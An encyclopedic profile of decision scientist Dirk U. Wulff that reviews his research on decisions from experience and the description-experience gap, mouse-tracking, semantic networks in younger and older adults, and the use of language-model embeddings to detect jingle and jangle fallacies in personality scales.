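# Dirk U. Wulff: from decision science to large language models in behavioral research

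## Training, posts and research on learning about risk from experience

Dirk U. Wulff is a cognitive and decision scientist who studies how people search for information and what they learn from it. He is a senior research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he heads the research area Search and Learning, and a senior adjunct researcher at the University of Basel in Switzerland. He first studied how people learn about a risk by trying it out instead of reading about it. He then added mouse-tracking and networks of word meaning, and since about 2023 he has worked mainly with large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, mainly to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions.

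### Career

Wulff finished his doctorate in psychology at the University of Basel in 2015. The university's repository lists his thesis, *Information search in experience-based choice and valuation* (2015), under its Faculty of Psychology, with Ralph Hertwig as advisor and Jörg Rieskamp on the committee. A list of theses at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development also gives Basel. Wulff's staff page at the institute gives "University of Berlin", but the thesis record is better evidence. Hertwig's career may explain the error. He was a professor in Basel from 2005 and moved to Berlin in 2012 as a director of the Max Planck institute, according to the institute's page *Ralph Hertwig*. Wulff's papers from 2015 list addresses in both Basel and Berlin.

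He stayed in Berlin as a postdoc until 2016, then worked as a researcher in Basel until 2022 and returned to Berlin in 2023. In Basel he taught seminars on neural networks and on natural language processing and founded The R Bootcamp, a group of data scientists who teach the programming language R, according to his former University of Basel page. He won the Otto Hahn Medal for his thesis, an award the Max Planck Society gives to up to 30 young researchers a year; the institute announced it in *Dirk Wulff has received the Otto Hahn Medal 2015* (2016).

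Hertwig supervised Wulff's thesis and had co-written the 2004 article that most researchers cite for the task Wulff later used. Thomas Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, had worked with Hertwig on whether people's search patterns predict their choices, and he co-wrote most of Wulff's early papers. Rui Mata, who heads the University of Basel's Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences, studies how people respond to risk across the lifespan. His first joint publication with Wulff in the university's repository dates from 2019, and their collaboration contributed much to the later work on word meaning and language models.

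### The sampling task and the description-experience gap

In most research on risky choice, researchers tell participants the odds. For example, a participant might choose between a 10% chance of winning 32, and otherwise nothing, and a certain payment of 3. People seldom get this information outside the laboratory. Someone who starts a business or goes on a first date has to rely on their experience so far. Psychologists call such choices decisions from experience.

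Researchers study them with what Hertwig and Wulff (2022), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call a "computerized money machine". The participant sees two buttons on a screen and knows nothing about either. Each click draws one outcome at random from the option behind the button. In the sampling version of the task, which Wulff has used throughout, these draws cost nothing and pay nothing. The participant clicks for as long as she likes, in any order, and then makes one choice that counts. Other versions pay out on every click, so the participant has to balance learning about the options against earning money from them.

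If she draws seven times from the option with the 10% prize, the probability that she never sees the prize is 0.9^7, or about 48%. In that case she has seen only zeros from that option and only threes from the other, so the choice looks obvious. If she does see the prize, it makes up at least one of her seven draws, or 14%, which is more than its true rate of 10%. So two people sampling the same two options can face quite different problems, neither of which matches the written description.

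Seven draws is a realistic number, since the median participant in the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues drew 15 times across both options. When people read the odds of this problem, 48% took the gamble; when they sampled, 20% did. With a gamble that pays 4 at 80% against a sure 3, the difference ran the other way: 36% took the gamble after reading and 88% after sampling. People who sample behave as if the rare event (the prize of 32 in one problem, the zero in the other) mattered less than its probability warrants, while people who read the odds behave as if it mattered more. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reprints these figures as the standard illustration of this difference in choices, called the description-experience gap.

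Bad luck in sampling cannot easily account for a figure as low as 20%. If everyone drew seven times from the gamble and then chose the option with the better average, about 52% would take the gamble, because a single prize in seven draws gives an average of 4.6. This is only a rough check, since real participants draw varying numbers of times, but it indicates why researchers looked for further causes.

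### The thesis: people decide when to stop

The doctoral thesis is a collection of five papers. The first three focus on the fact that participants in the task decide for themselves when to stop clicking.

One suspected cause of the gap was recency, the tendency of the last draws to predict a person's choice better than the early ones. Wulff traced recency to the way people search rather than to forgetting, the more obvious explanation. A participant might draw six zeros and then the 32, stop at once, and pick the gamble. The second half of her draws favors the gamble and the first half does not, so an analyst who compares the two halves will find recency even if the participant remembered all seven draws perfectly and gave each the same weight. The pattern comes from her decision to stop just after a striking draw. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. A researcher who collects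 data until the result looks good will get too many good-looking results.

The third paper links how long people search to what they prefer. If a person's preferences determine how long she searches, her final choice depends partly on that search, and Wulff suggests that the search may reveal her preferences better than the choice does. The last two papers are more applied. One connects the gap to how shoppers use different formats of online product reviews, and the other discusses whether formats that let people experience a risk could help with private and corporate decisions.

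Wulff's clearest test of the link between preference and search is an experiment with Hills and Hertwig, reported in *How short- and long-run aspirations impact search and choice* (2015). The paper starts from an anecdote about the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered his lunch companions a coin toss in which they could win $200 or lose $100. One colleague declined a single toss but said he would gladly take a hundred. The experiment tested whether people who have to sample the options before choosing also search differently depending on whether they will play once or many times.

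They gave 124 Basel students 16 problems each. In the 12 key problems, one option had the higher average payoff but relied on a rare, large prize, while the other paid a small amount always or most of the time. In the single-play condition, the bonus came from one random draw from one chosen option, multiplied by 100. In the multi-play condition, it came from 100 separate draws. The expected bonus and the buttons were the same in both conditions, but the two goals call for different amounts of sampling. In their simulation, about 4 draws per option were enough to find, with 80% reliability, the option more likely to pay something, whereas about 34 were needed to find the one with the higher average.

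Students in the multi-play condition took about 10.6 more draws per problem than those in the single-play condition, and they chose the higher-average option 63% of the time against 49%. What students saw in the extra draws could explain part of the difference in choices, so the researchers looked only at cases in which the student had seen the rare prize and measured how often the student chose the option with the better average in their own sample. The difference remained, at 76% against 58%. A third group, working under the sampling task's usual payment rule, searched and chose much like the single-play group. This suggests that participants in studies using the standard task are thinking about a single play, which gives them some reason to neglect rare prizes.

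Hills and Hertwig reported in 2010 that people who switch often between options tend to choose differently from people who switch rarely, and they speculated that the two styles reflect different goals. The experiment went against this idea, because changing the students' goals did not change how often they switched. Scores on a working memory test did not predict how much the students searched or what they chose. The groups had only about 40 students each and the effect on search was moderate (p = 0.02), so the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain. Students in the single-play group chose the option that had paid out more often in their samples in only 56% of cases, which does not fit the theory neatly.

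Still, random assignment lets the study support a causal claim that the 2010 correlations could not. That claim implies that economists can be misled when they infer preferences from choices, as they commonly do. For example, a person who badly wants to win something now might draw a few times, never see the big prize, and take the sure amount because the alternative looks like a sure zero. We can infer almost nothing about her attitude to risk from that choice. A second person with a milder version of the same wish might draw a little longer, see the prize and turn the gamble down. The usual method would classify the second person as risk averse and the first as roughly neutral, which is the wrong way round.

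### The 2018 meta-analysis

By the mid-2010s, dozens of experiments had compared decisions from description with decisions from experience, and they disagreed about how large the gap was and what caused it. Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig asked the original researchers for their raw data instead of averaging the published results. They obtained 80 data sets with 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people, plus 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people. Because the data included every draw, they could test explanations that the original studies had not considered.

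Wulff and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. On the simpler measure, choices made as if the rare event counted for less were on average 9.7 percentage points more common after sampling than after reading. The other measure uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people give small stated probabilities too much weight. The share of choices the theory predicted correctly was 13.4 percentage points lower after sampling than after reading. Both results held after corrections for publication bias.

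The gap varies greatly with the kind of problem. It is 20.2 points when people choose between a gamble and a sure payment. When they choose between two gambles, it is about 7.5 points, and nearly zero on the simpler measure. Rarer events widen the gap, but only when one option is certain, and it shrinks somewhat as participants work through more problems. Whether the choices earned real money made no detectable difference.

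The authors think it is too early to say whether the gap is mostly peculiar to choices between a gamble and a sure payment, and their reasons are fair. When both options contain rare events, the distortions can cancel out. The two measures of the gap predicted the same option in 40% of the choices between two gambles, compared with 13% of the choices with a sure option, and no gap could have appeared in those cases. Two studies also supplied more than half of all the choices between two gambles. The same caution applies to evidence for a large gap, because most earlier experiments paired a gamble with a sure payment, the format in which the effect is largest.

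#### Small samples

Of the three explanations the meta-analysis took up, reliance on small samples does best. The median participant drew 20 times per problem, and only 14 times when one option was certain. In 36% of trials people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes, typically the rare one. There is a mathematical reason why this biases experience instead of merely adding noise. The number of times an event with probability p turns up in N draws follows a binomial distribution, whose skewness is

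(1 − 2p) / √(N p (1 − p)).

For a rare event, the skewness is positive and grows as p or N gets smaller. A few people then see the event far too often, while many see it too rarely or never. For p = 0.1, the skewness is about 1.0 at seven draws and 0.6 at twenty.

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error and prospect theory fully explain decisions from experience. To test this, Wulff and colleagues selected the 3,681 trials in the pooled data in which the frequencies a person saw were within 10% of the true probabilities, which nearly eliminated sampling error. The gap remained, appearing in five of the six problems with enough such trials to examine separately. The selected trials are less than a tenth of the total, and people who happen to draw a representative sample may differ from the rest, but experiments that removed sampling error in other ways had also tended to find a gap.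 The strong version of Fox and Hadar's claim looks wrong, although sampling error remains the largest single cause of the gap.

#### Recency

The meta-analysis results on recency largely match those in the thesis. Of 21 earlier analyses, ten had found recency, nine had found no effect of order, and two had found the opposite. The raw data explained most of this disagreement. When participants decided for themselves when to stop, late draws predicted the choice better than early ones by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the difference was close to zero. If forgetting caused recency, the effect should have been larger in the fixed sequences, because they were longer on average.

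Optional stopping fits this result. So does the possibility that people who control their own search update a running evaluation of each option after every draw, while people who must take a fixed number of draws wait until the end to evaluate. The paper calls neither account fully satisfying. It also points out that optional stopping cannot by itself make people underweight rare events, so recency, whatever its cause, does little to explain the gap.

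#### Weighting of probabilities

The remaining explanation is that people weight probabilities differently when they learn them from experience, but the evidence is mixed. Of 32 published analyses, 12 inferred that people who sample give rare events too little weight, 14 inferred that they give them too much, and six fell in between or reached no conclusion. Wulff and colleagues separated choices between two gambles from choices between a gamble and a sure payment. For two gambles, sampled choices fitted the same curve as described choices, with rare events weighted too heavily. For a gamble against a sure payment, the best fit showed almost no distortion. They advise caution about these fits because most of the experiments did not use problems varied enough to determine a weighting curve.

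A simpler possibility is that samplers do not use probabilities. A person can add up what each button has paid, divide by the number of draws and choose the button with the higher average. After sampling, people chose the option with the better average in their own draws 66% of the time if they had seen every outcome, and 89% of the time if they had missed one. After reading about the options, they chose the one with the better expected value only 55% of the time. This pattern is consistent with samplers averaging their draws. If they are averaging, a curve fitted to their choices would not describe how they think.

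### What people are looking for when they search

The models of the time predicted what people would choose from their samples but explained little about why people clicked one button rather than the other, or why they stopped. Spektor and Wulff (2024) examined that question in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, using the data from the meta-analysis. Mikhail Spektor, the first author, works on decision making at VinUniversity in Hanoi and at Warwick. The study included only participants who had controlled their own search, which left 2,638 people and 1,065,753 draws.

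For each draw, Spektor and Wulff calculated an idealized learner's uncertainty about an option's average payoff as σ²/κ + δ. They call the first term estimation uncertainty. Here σ² stands for how much the outcomes vary, and κ grows with the number of draws, so the term shrinks as the person draws more. The second term, δ, represents structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the option can pay. It is enormous while the person has yet to see one of the option's outcomes, and drops to zero once they have seen them all.

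A person who wants to reduce estimation uncertainty should click the option with the larger first part. This rule matched 58.6% of draws, against 50% by chance. Adding the search for unseen outcomes raised the match to 62.9%. A third rule, to click whichever option looks better so far, matched 51.5%, barely above chance. People in this task mostly do not keep sampling the option they like. When individuals were classified, 47.5% were mainly looking for missing outcomes, 14.7% were mainly refining their estimates, and 32.4% fitted none of the rules. That leaves a large share of participants unexplained, and the matching rates are modest.

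The result is also odd because the value of δ depends on how many outcomes an option really has, and participants acted as if they knew this number when they did not. Among people who had seen two outcomes from one option and one from the other, 73.5% of draws went to the second option when it was a gamble with an outcome still hidden. This preference was largely absent when the second option was a sure payment, which had no other outcome to find.

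Spektor and Wulff propose that people learn the structure of the problems during the experiment. Instructions help a little at the start, but experience within the session helps more. After 154 people first met four different outcomes in one problem, the share of their draws aimed at finding a missing outcome rose from 55% to 66% in later problems. People may also reason that if a choice looks too easy, they haven't yet seen all its outcomes, since experimenters rarely set easy problems. Spektor and Wulff have less evidence for this last idea, and part of the effect could arise without such reasoning, because a sample with a missing outcome tends to have an average far from what the person has come to expect.

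Decisions about when to stop were similarly mixed. In 90.6% of cases, people stopped when their combined uncertainty was at its lowest. Most kept drawing for a while after they had seen every outcome, but some stopped as soon as the last new one appeared. That outcome is usually the rare one, so rare events cluster at the end of the sequences. This is the same optional stopping described in the thesis, found here in a million draws.

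The third kind of uncertainty in the title is computational, the risk of getting the sums wrong, and the evidence for it comes from the sample sizes. Among samples of 11 or more, totals ending in 0 were the most common, though they should have been the least common if people stopped at random. People split their draws equally between the two options in 43.8% of the samples with totals ending in 0, against 23.1% of those with other even totals. A plausible reason is that ten draws from each option make the averages easy to compare, but a liking for round numbers would produce the same pattern, and nobody asked the participants why they stopped when they did.

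Spektor and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis was exploratory and relied on experiments that other researchers had designed to study choice, almost all of them using abstract lotteries with a handful of possible outcomes. In *The future of decisions from experience*, Olschewski and colleagues (2023) trace that simplicity to the field's origins, when researchers wanted a task they could compare with a written description. The simple task served that purpose well, but a restaurant or a job has more than two or three possible payoffs, and whether people search for a missing outcome when they cannot guess how many there are remains an open question.

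## Mouse-tracking and networks of word meaning

The sampling task records which options a person examines, but not how they turn what they have seen into a preference. In Basel, from 2016 to 2022, Wulff worked on mouse-tracking, a method intended to capture that step. Researchers record the path of the cursor while a person chooses and infer from it how the decision unfolded. During this period he also studied networks of word meaning. Averaging creates a statistical problem in both lines of work, because the average of many trials or people can have a shape that no single trial or person has.

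### Recording a decision as a path

In *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a replication of an early experiment by Dale and colleagues. A participant clicks a start button at the bottom center of the screen, and an animal's name, such as "whale", appears. She then clicks one of two categories in the upper corners, "fish" or "mammal". A whale is an atypical mammal, so she should be more drawn to the wrong answer than she would be for a horse. Meanwhile, the software records the cursor's position at fixed intervals, for example every 10 milliseconds.

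The raw paths are hard to compare. In the repeat experiment, 60 people each sorted 19 animals, and the recordings ranged from 72 to 2,159 points. Researchers therefore flip the paths so they all end on the same side, shift them to a common starting point and resample them to the same number of points. Resampling at equal time intervals, usually to 101 points, preserves the timing of the movement, while resampling at equal distances along the path brings out its shape.

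Most studies then reduce each path to a single number. A common one is the maximum deviation, which is the farthest the cursor gets from a straight line between the start and the chosen answer. Others are the area between the path and that line, and the number of times the cursor changes direction. These measures overlap heavily, and in the animal data a single underlying dimension accounted for 53% of their variation.

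### What a smooth average can hide

When researchers average many mouse paths, they typically get a smooth curve that bends toward the rejected option, and bends further when the choice is harder. Early mouse-tracking researchers thought the curve showed how the decision unfolded. They believed that both options attract the person at once, the balance between them shifts gradually, and the hand follows that balance from moment to moment. *Continuous Dynamics in Real-Time Cognition* presents the general theory that thought is a continuously changing pattern of neural activity rather than a series of separate steps, and uses mouse-tracking as part of the evidence.

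Wulff, Haslbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Mouse-tracking*, objected that the average cursor path may not resemble the paths in individual trials. Suppose the cursor goes straight to the answer in 90 of 100 trials and swings out by 200 pixels before turning back in the other 10. The average deviation is 20 pixels, which looks like a mild, steady pull toward the other option, though no trial has a 20-pixel curve. If a harder task doubles the number of swings to 20, the average rises to 40 pixels. The pull then seems stronger in every trial, when people have only changed their minds more often. Averaging also blurs abrupt turns into a smooth bend because they come at different moments in different trials.

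A researcher can sort the paths in a data set by shape to find out which kinds it contains. The distance between two paths is the sum of the distances between their corresponding points, and a clustering algorithm groups paths that lie close together. In the animal data, Wulff and colleagues set the algorithm to form five groups. Two groups, with 34% and 33% of the paths, showed nearly the same straight movement, because the algorithm tends to make groups of similar size. The other three held curved paths, paths that went to the wrong answer first, and paths that reversed twice.

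So the result depends on how many groups the researcher asks for. *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (Haslbeck and Wulff, 2016) deals with a general way to choose that number. To measure instability, researchers draw two random resamples of the data, cluster both, and count the pairs of objects that one solution groups together and the other separates. A good number of clusters should produce little disagreement. But disagreement also falls as the number grows, simply because most pairs then end up apart in both solutions. If an algorithm assigned objects at random to k equally large clusters, two solutions would disagree on a share 2(1/k)(1 − 1/k) of the pairs, which is 50% for two clusters and only 18% for ten. Haslbeck and Wulff correct for the sizes of the clusters, and their measure outperformed the other instability measures, particularly when the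 number of clusters was large.

No correction can guarantee the right grouping, and the groups still change from one data set to the next. For testing hypotheses, Wulff and colleagues therefore prefer to match each path to the nearest of several fixed prototypes. Their software, mousetrap, supplies five, which they derived from many published data sets. With typical animals, 68% of the paths were straight and 9% contained an abrupt change of direction, compared with 52% and 25% with atypical ones. Their significance test treats the 1,064 trials as independent, although only 60 people produced them. This overstates the certainty, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

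These results count against the idea that the hand continuously traces a gradual decision. They are weaker evidence about the decision itself, because a person could weigh the options gradually but move the mouse only at certain moments. Wulff and colleagues found dips in speed in every type of path except the straight one, which is consistent with people moving in a few separate bursts. The equipment also affects the paths, which are more uniform on touchscreens than with a mouse.

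Mousetrap carries out all these steps in the programming language R. It imports recordings, aligns and resamples the paths, calculates the summary measures, and maps where the paths run, so that a researcher can look for distinct types before averaging the paths. It can also cluster the paths or match them to the prototypes. Companion tools record the cursor in laboratory and online experiments. Pascal Kieslich maintains the package, according to CRAN's *Package {mousetrap}*, and Wulff is one of several researchers who developed it.

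### Inferring a network of words

A semantic network is a model of word knowledge in which words are nodes and links connect related words. Researchers can't observe such a network directly, so they infer it from people's answers. In free association, a person names the first words that a cue brings to mind. For "cat", common answers are "dog", "feline", "meow" and "purr". Researchers can link each cue to the answers it prompts, or link two cues that prompt similar answers.

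Another source is the lists people give when asked to "name all the animals you can". People tend to name related animals together, so researchers link words that appear close to each other in a list. If the rule is to link words up to two places apart, the list "dog, cat, mouse, rabbit" links every pair except dog and rabbit. The researcher applies the rule to all the lists from a group and keeps only the pairs that came up more than once and more often than chance would predict. This gives one network for the whole group. Researchers still usually build networks from such lists at the group level, according to *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026).

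A word's neighbors are the words it is linked to, and its clustering is the share of pairs of neighbors that are linked to each other. For example, a network might contain cat, rat, dog and mouse, with links between every pair except dog and mouse. Dog's two neighbors, cat and rat, are linked, so its clustering is 1, and the same is true of mouse. Cat has three neighbors, and two of the three pairs they form are linked, so its clustering is 2/3, as is rat's. The average across the four words is 0.83.

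Path length is the smallest number of links between two words. It is 2 for dog and mouse and 1 for the other five pairs, so the average is 1.17. Removing the link between cat and rat raises the average only to 1.33 but reduces clustering to zero. At least in a small network, clustering can depend heavily on whether the researcher's rule keeps a particular link.

### Word networks in younger and older adults

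Older adults do worse than younger ones on many memory tests, although their vocabulary is larger. The usual explanation is cognitive decline, but Ramscar and colleagues proposed in 2014 that older people have more to search through, just as it takes longer to find a book in a larger library. In *The Aging Lexicon*, Wulff, Hills and colleagues (2016) asked whether the structure of word knowledge changes as well as its size. They used lists of the animals that 284 people each named in one minute, and split the sample at the median age into a "younger" group aged 29 to 65 and an older group aged 66 to 94.

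The older group named fewer animals per person (18.8 compared with 22) but a greater variety relative to the number of words they produced. Their network had less clustering and mostly longer paths. The authors warned that a list reflects how people search their memory as well as what is in it, and that age may affect the search.

Wulff, Hills and Mata (2022) returned to the question with more data in *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults*. When people had ten minutes instead of one, the older adults named about as many animals as the younger ones. Across four sets of lists, the older groups' networks had fewer links per word and longer paths, though the difference was statistically reliable in only one set for links and in three for paths. The earlier result on clustering did not hold up well in the lists, as it varied between data sets and with the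 settings of the inference method.

They also built a network for each individual. In Berlin, 36 younger and 36 older adults rated the relatedness of all 1,953 pairs of 63 animals, then rated 300 of those pairs again. The older adults' networks were sparser, with longer paths and less clustering. These differences came mainly from weakly related animals, and most were no longer statistically reliable once the researchers removed the weaker links.

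The links in the networks are the ratings themselves, so a sparser network means that older people gave lower ratings on average. Wulff and colleagues doubt that the two age groups just used the scale differently, because both groups' lowest and highest ratings were similar. That answers the most obvious objection, but the groups could still have used the middle of the scale differently.

Some of the findings fit the view that experience reshapes word knowledge. Older adults' networks resembled one another less than younger adults' did (an average overlap of 0.33 against 0.45, where 1 means identical), which makes sense if each person had accumulated different experiences. But the study could not separate a change in knowledge from a change in how people search it, and it compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they aged. Network structure also typically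 shared only about 3% of its variance with scores on cognitive tests, which is weak support for the idea that it explains older adults' performance.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure people's experiences, networks and performance together. In *Using Network Science to Understand the Aging Lexicon*, Wulff, De Deyne and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could map individuals' networks on a large scale. Four younger and four older German speakers each gave 10,800 free associations over several weeks. The older adults' networks were larger and sparser, except for one that looked more like the younger adults' networks. The pilot showed that individuals will complete such a task, but eight people are too few to establish much about aging.

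### How much data one person's network needs

Samuel Aeschbach, who had worked on the pilot, led a simulation to test what can be learned from such data. In *Measuring individual semantic networks*, Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2024) simulated 250 people with known semantic networks, generated answers from those networks, and checked how well they could recover the networks from the answers. They compared 54 designs, which differed in the task (free association or ratings), the number of cue words (10, 100 or 1,000), the variety of the cues, and the number of responses per cue (3, 30 or 300).

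About 70% of the estimates missed the true value by more than 30%, and the worst was 7,730% too high. Researchers therefore cannot compare clustering values from studies that used different tasks. The estimates were better at capturing differences between people. They correlated with the true values at 0.5 or more in half of the cases overall, and in 57% of cases with 30 responses per cue, against 25% with three. Using more cues helped researchers draw conclusions about a person's whole vocabulary. The paper recommends moderate numbers of cues and responses per cue, and a varied set of words. The middle settings, 100 cues with 30 responses each, require 3,000 responses from one person.

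This supports comparing age groups within a single design, as the 2022 study did, but Aeschbach and colleagues say that study's results probably do not extend beyond animals. A later paper from another group, *Reduced age differences in semantic memory networks*, reports smaller age differences with semantically diverse associations. The simulation cannot show whether experience or decline explains the age differences, because all the simulated people searched their networks the same way.

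### What "risk" means to people

Psychologists often measure risk taking by asking people how willing they are to take risks. If one respondent thinks of car accidents and another of the stock market, they are answering different questions. Wulff's earlier research concerned how people learn the odds of a particular gamble, but in *On the semantic representation of risk*, Wulff and Mata (2022) used free association to study what the word "risk" means to people.

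They asked 1,205 Germans aged 17 to 87 for five words that "risk" brought to mind, and then for five more in response to each of those, or 30 words per person. They counted two first-round words as related if those words prompted similar answers in the second round. A clustering algorithm sorted the 307 words given by at least three people into five groups, which the authors called Threat, Fortune, Activity, Investment and Analysis.

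Threat made up 37.5% of first-round responses, and 43% of participants named "danger". Fortune, with words such as "money", "profit" and "fun", made up 30.4%. In repeated clustering on resampled data, most words in Threat, Fortune and Investment stayed together, but fewer than half of those in Activity and Analysis did, so those two groups are better treated as loose collections.

Existing Dutch and English association data showed much the same structure, although English speakers named Fortune words more often than Threat words. The paper presents this similarity as a sign of a universal concept, but German, Dutch and English are closely related, so the evidence is thin. Older people named more threats and fewer good outcomes than younger people, as did women compared with men.

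People whose words were closer to Fortune also reported taking more risks, and those whose words were closer to Threat reported taking fewer. The five groups predicted risk taking better than age and gender did, but they accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation between people, or 4.8% together with age and gender. That is too little to predict much about any individual. The study also measured only self-reported risk taking, and the correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who enjoy taking risks may come to associate the word "risk" with fun.

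Wulff and Mata also tried predicting risk taking from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model had derived for each word from large amounts of text. The embeddings did slightly worse than the five groups, at 1.9%. Wulff's Basel seminars on neural networks and natural language processing covered similar topics and were early signs of his later turn to language models. The language seminar was about analyzing digitized text to test psychological theories, according to his University of Basel page.

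## Language models as tools for psychology

The study of what "risk" means to people used embeddings of single words. Newer language models produce embeddings of whole sentences, such as the items in personality questionnaires. Since about 2023, Wulff has used these models mainly to compare what different questionnaires measure, and he has argued for particular ways of using them in research.

### Turning sentences into numbers

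A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science* (Hussain, Binz and colleagues, 2024) explains how. The model splits the text into words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and assigns each piece a list of numbers. At first, "rock" has the same numbers whether the text is about music or geology. Each layer then recomputes every piece's numbers as a weighted mixture of information from the other pieces, so the final numbers for "rock" reflect the words around it. The average of the final lists is the text's embedding.

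To compare two embeddings a and b, researchers usually calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths. As an invented example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (4, 3) for "Follow a schedule", (3, 4) for "Make plans and stick to them" and (4, −3) for "Warm up quickly to others". All three have length 5. The similarity of the two planning items is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while that of "Follow a schedule" and "Warm up quickly to others" is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. The embeddings in Wulff's main study have 768 numbers each.

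### Jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists commit the jingle fallacy when they use one name for different traits. For example, two questionnaires have a scale called "orderliness", but one covers leaving a mess in one's room and the other covers disliking routine. Psychologists commit the jangle fallacy when they use different names for one trait. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" may be an example, since "I finish whatever I begin" could be an item for either. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) reports that the American Psychological Association's test database contains more than 38,000 named constructs (traits, attitudes and the like), so there are many opportunities for both mistakes.

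The established way to check for jingle and jangle fallacies is to give the same people several questionnaires and compare the answers, which is expensive and covers only a few scales at a time. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Wulff and Mata tried to do much of this from the text alone. They used a public collection of 4,452 personality items, which form 459 scales with 277 distinct trait names. They computed an embedding for each item, averaged the item embeddings within each scale to get an embedding for the scale, and embedded the trait names separately. They could then compare any two scales by content and by name. A jingle fallacy shows up as similar names with dissimilar content, and a jangle fallacy as similar content with dissimilar names.

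#### How well the embeddings predict people's answers

The method is useful only if items with similar embeddings also get similar answers from people. Wulff and Mata fine-tuned MPNet, an open model, on 200,000 pairs of personality items from data sets of people's answers. They then compared its predictions with the observed correlations in five large data sets.

Predicted and observed correlations agreed almost perfectly for items used in training (r = 0.96), but less closely for new items (0.64) and new scales (0.63). The results for new material are the relevant ones for judging an unfamiliar questionnaire, and a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. That is still a strong result for a method that needs no new participants. The embeddings also predicted how consistently people answer the items within a scale, with a correlation of 0.61 for new material. *Language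 Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text Alone* describes a similar model, SurveyBot3000, which Hommel and Arslan developed at about the same time, so the finding does not depend on one team's model.

Wulff and Mata ignore the direction of a correlation in all of their comparisons. An item about worrying and an item about staying calm count as closely related, though people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other.

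#### Finding the fallacies

Wulff and Mata decided how similar two scales must be to count as the same by considering how many traits might exist. If there were only five, each with an equal share of the scales, about four in five pairs of scales would measure different traits, so they treated the lowest 80% of similarities as "different". If there were 100, about one pair in 100 would measure the same trait, so they treated only the top 1% as "same". For content, the cut-offs were cosines of 0.37 and 0.64. Wulff and Mata call the rule arbitrary but principled. Other cut-offs change the number of fallacies considerably but not the balance between the two kinds.

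With these cut-offs they found 340 candidate jingle fallacies and 164 candidate jangle fallacies, or 504 in all, though the article elsewhere gives the total as 540. Only 5.9% of the jingle candidates pair two scales with the same trait name. The rest pair scales with near-synonymous names, such as "friendliness" and "amiability", where one scale measures irritability and the other sociability. Including near-synonyms makes the definition looser than usual, and it depends on the model's measure of which names mean the same.

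Most of the jangle candidates are less surprising than they sound, because the scales share items. The "conscientiousness" scale of one questionnaire and the "organization" scale of another share seven items. Only seven jangle candidates shared no items, so counting shared items would have flagged most of the others. But it would also have raised many false alarms, since 3,785 pairs shared one to three items without meeting the criterion for a fallacy.

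#### Regrouping and relabeling the scales

Wulff and Mata then looked for a better set of names. They used a clustering algorithm to group the scales by content and a second algorithm to give each group the best-fitting available name. They then counted the fallacies again for different numbers of groups. Few groups produce jingle fallacies because dissimilar scales have to share a name, while many groups produce jangle fallacies because similar scales end up under different names.

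The total number of fallacies was lowest, at 154, with 150 groups. Wulff and Mata prefer a solution with 68 groups and 228 fallacies (215 jingle and 13 jangle). It needs 75% fewer names than the original collection and has 58% fewer fallacies if the original total was 540, or 55% fewer if it was 504.

These percentages are weaker evidence that the new names are better than they seem. The same embeddings were used to group the scales and to count the fallacies, so some improvement was almost certain. A stronger test would be whether the regrouped scales predict outcomes such as health or job performance as well as the old ones. Wulff and Mata suggest a similar test for new scales built from individual items, but they have not run it.

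#### What similar wording cannot show

A scale is valid if it measures the trait it is meant to, and its wording can't establish that. *What are we really measuring?* argues that even correlations between items may come from similar language rather than a shared psychological process. If so, a model that predicts people's answers from the text may be predicting the effect of the language, and its accuracy is not evidence that the scale is valid. Embeddings could still identify redundant scales, because two scales that get the same answers are redundant whatever the cause.

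To decide whether two scales measure the same trait, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaires. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline for the evaluation of jingle and jangle fallacies*, recommends specifying in advance how strongly each scale should correlate with other variables. For example, if grit and conscientiousness are the same trait, their scales should correlate about equally with school grades.

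Merging scales can also destroy useful distinctions. *Beyond redundancy* warns that researchers who worry mainly about duplicates easily mistake conceptual diversity for needless proliferation. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata note, for example, that feeling stressed and having raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol are close in meaning, but a theory may need to keep them apart. They conclude that language models should inform expert debate, not replace it.

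### Open models and the rules for using them

Wulff and Mata published their fine-tuned model so that anyone can download it. A tutorial by Hussain and colleagues, including Mata and Wulff, teaches behavioral researchers to use such open models through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One example uses a task in which people repeatedly choose between two slot machines and learn from the payoffs. A version of Llama 2 predicted 82.9% of choices from the text of the earlier rounds, compared with 82.6% for a specialized psychological model. The models in the tutorial are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for choosing open models still apply.

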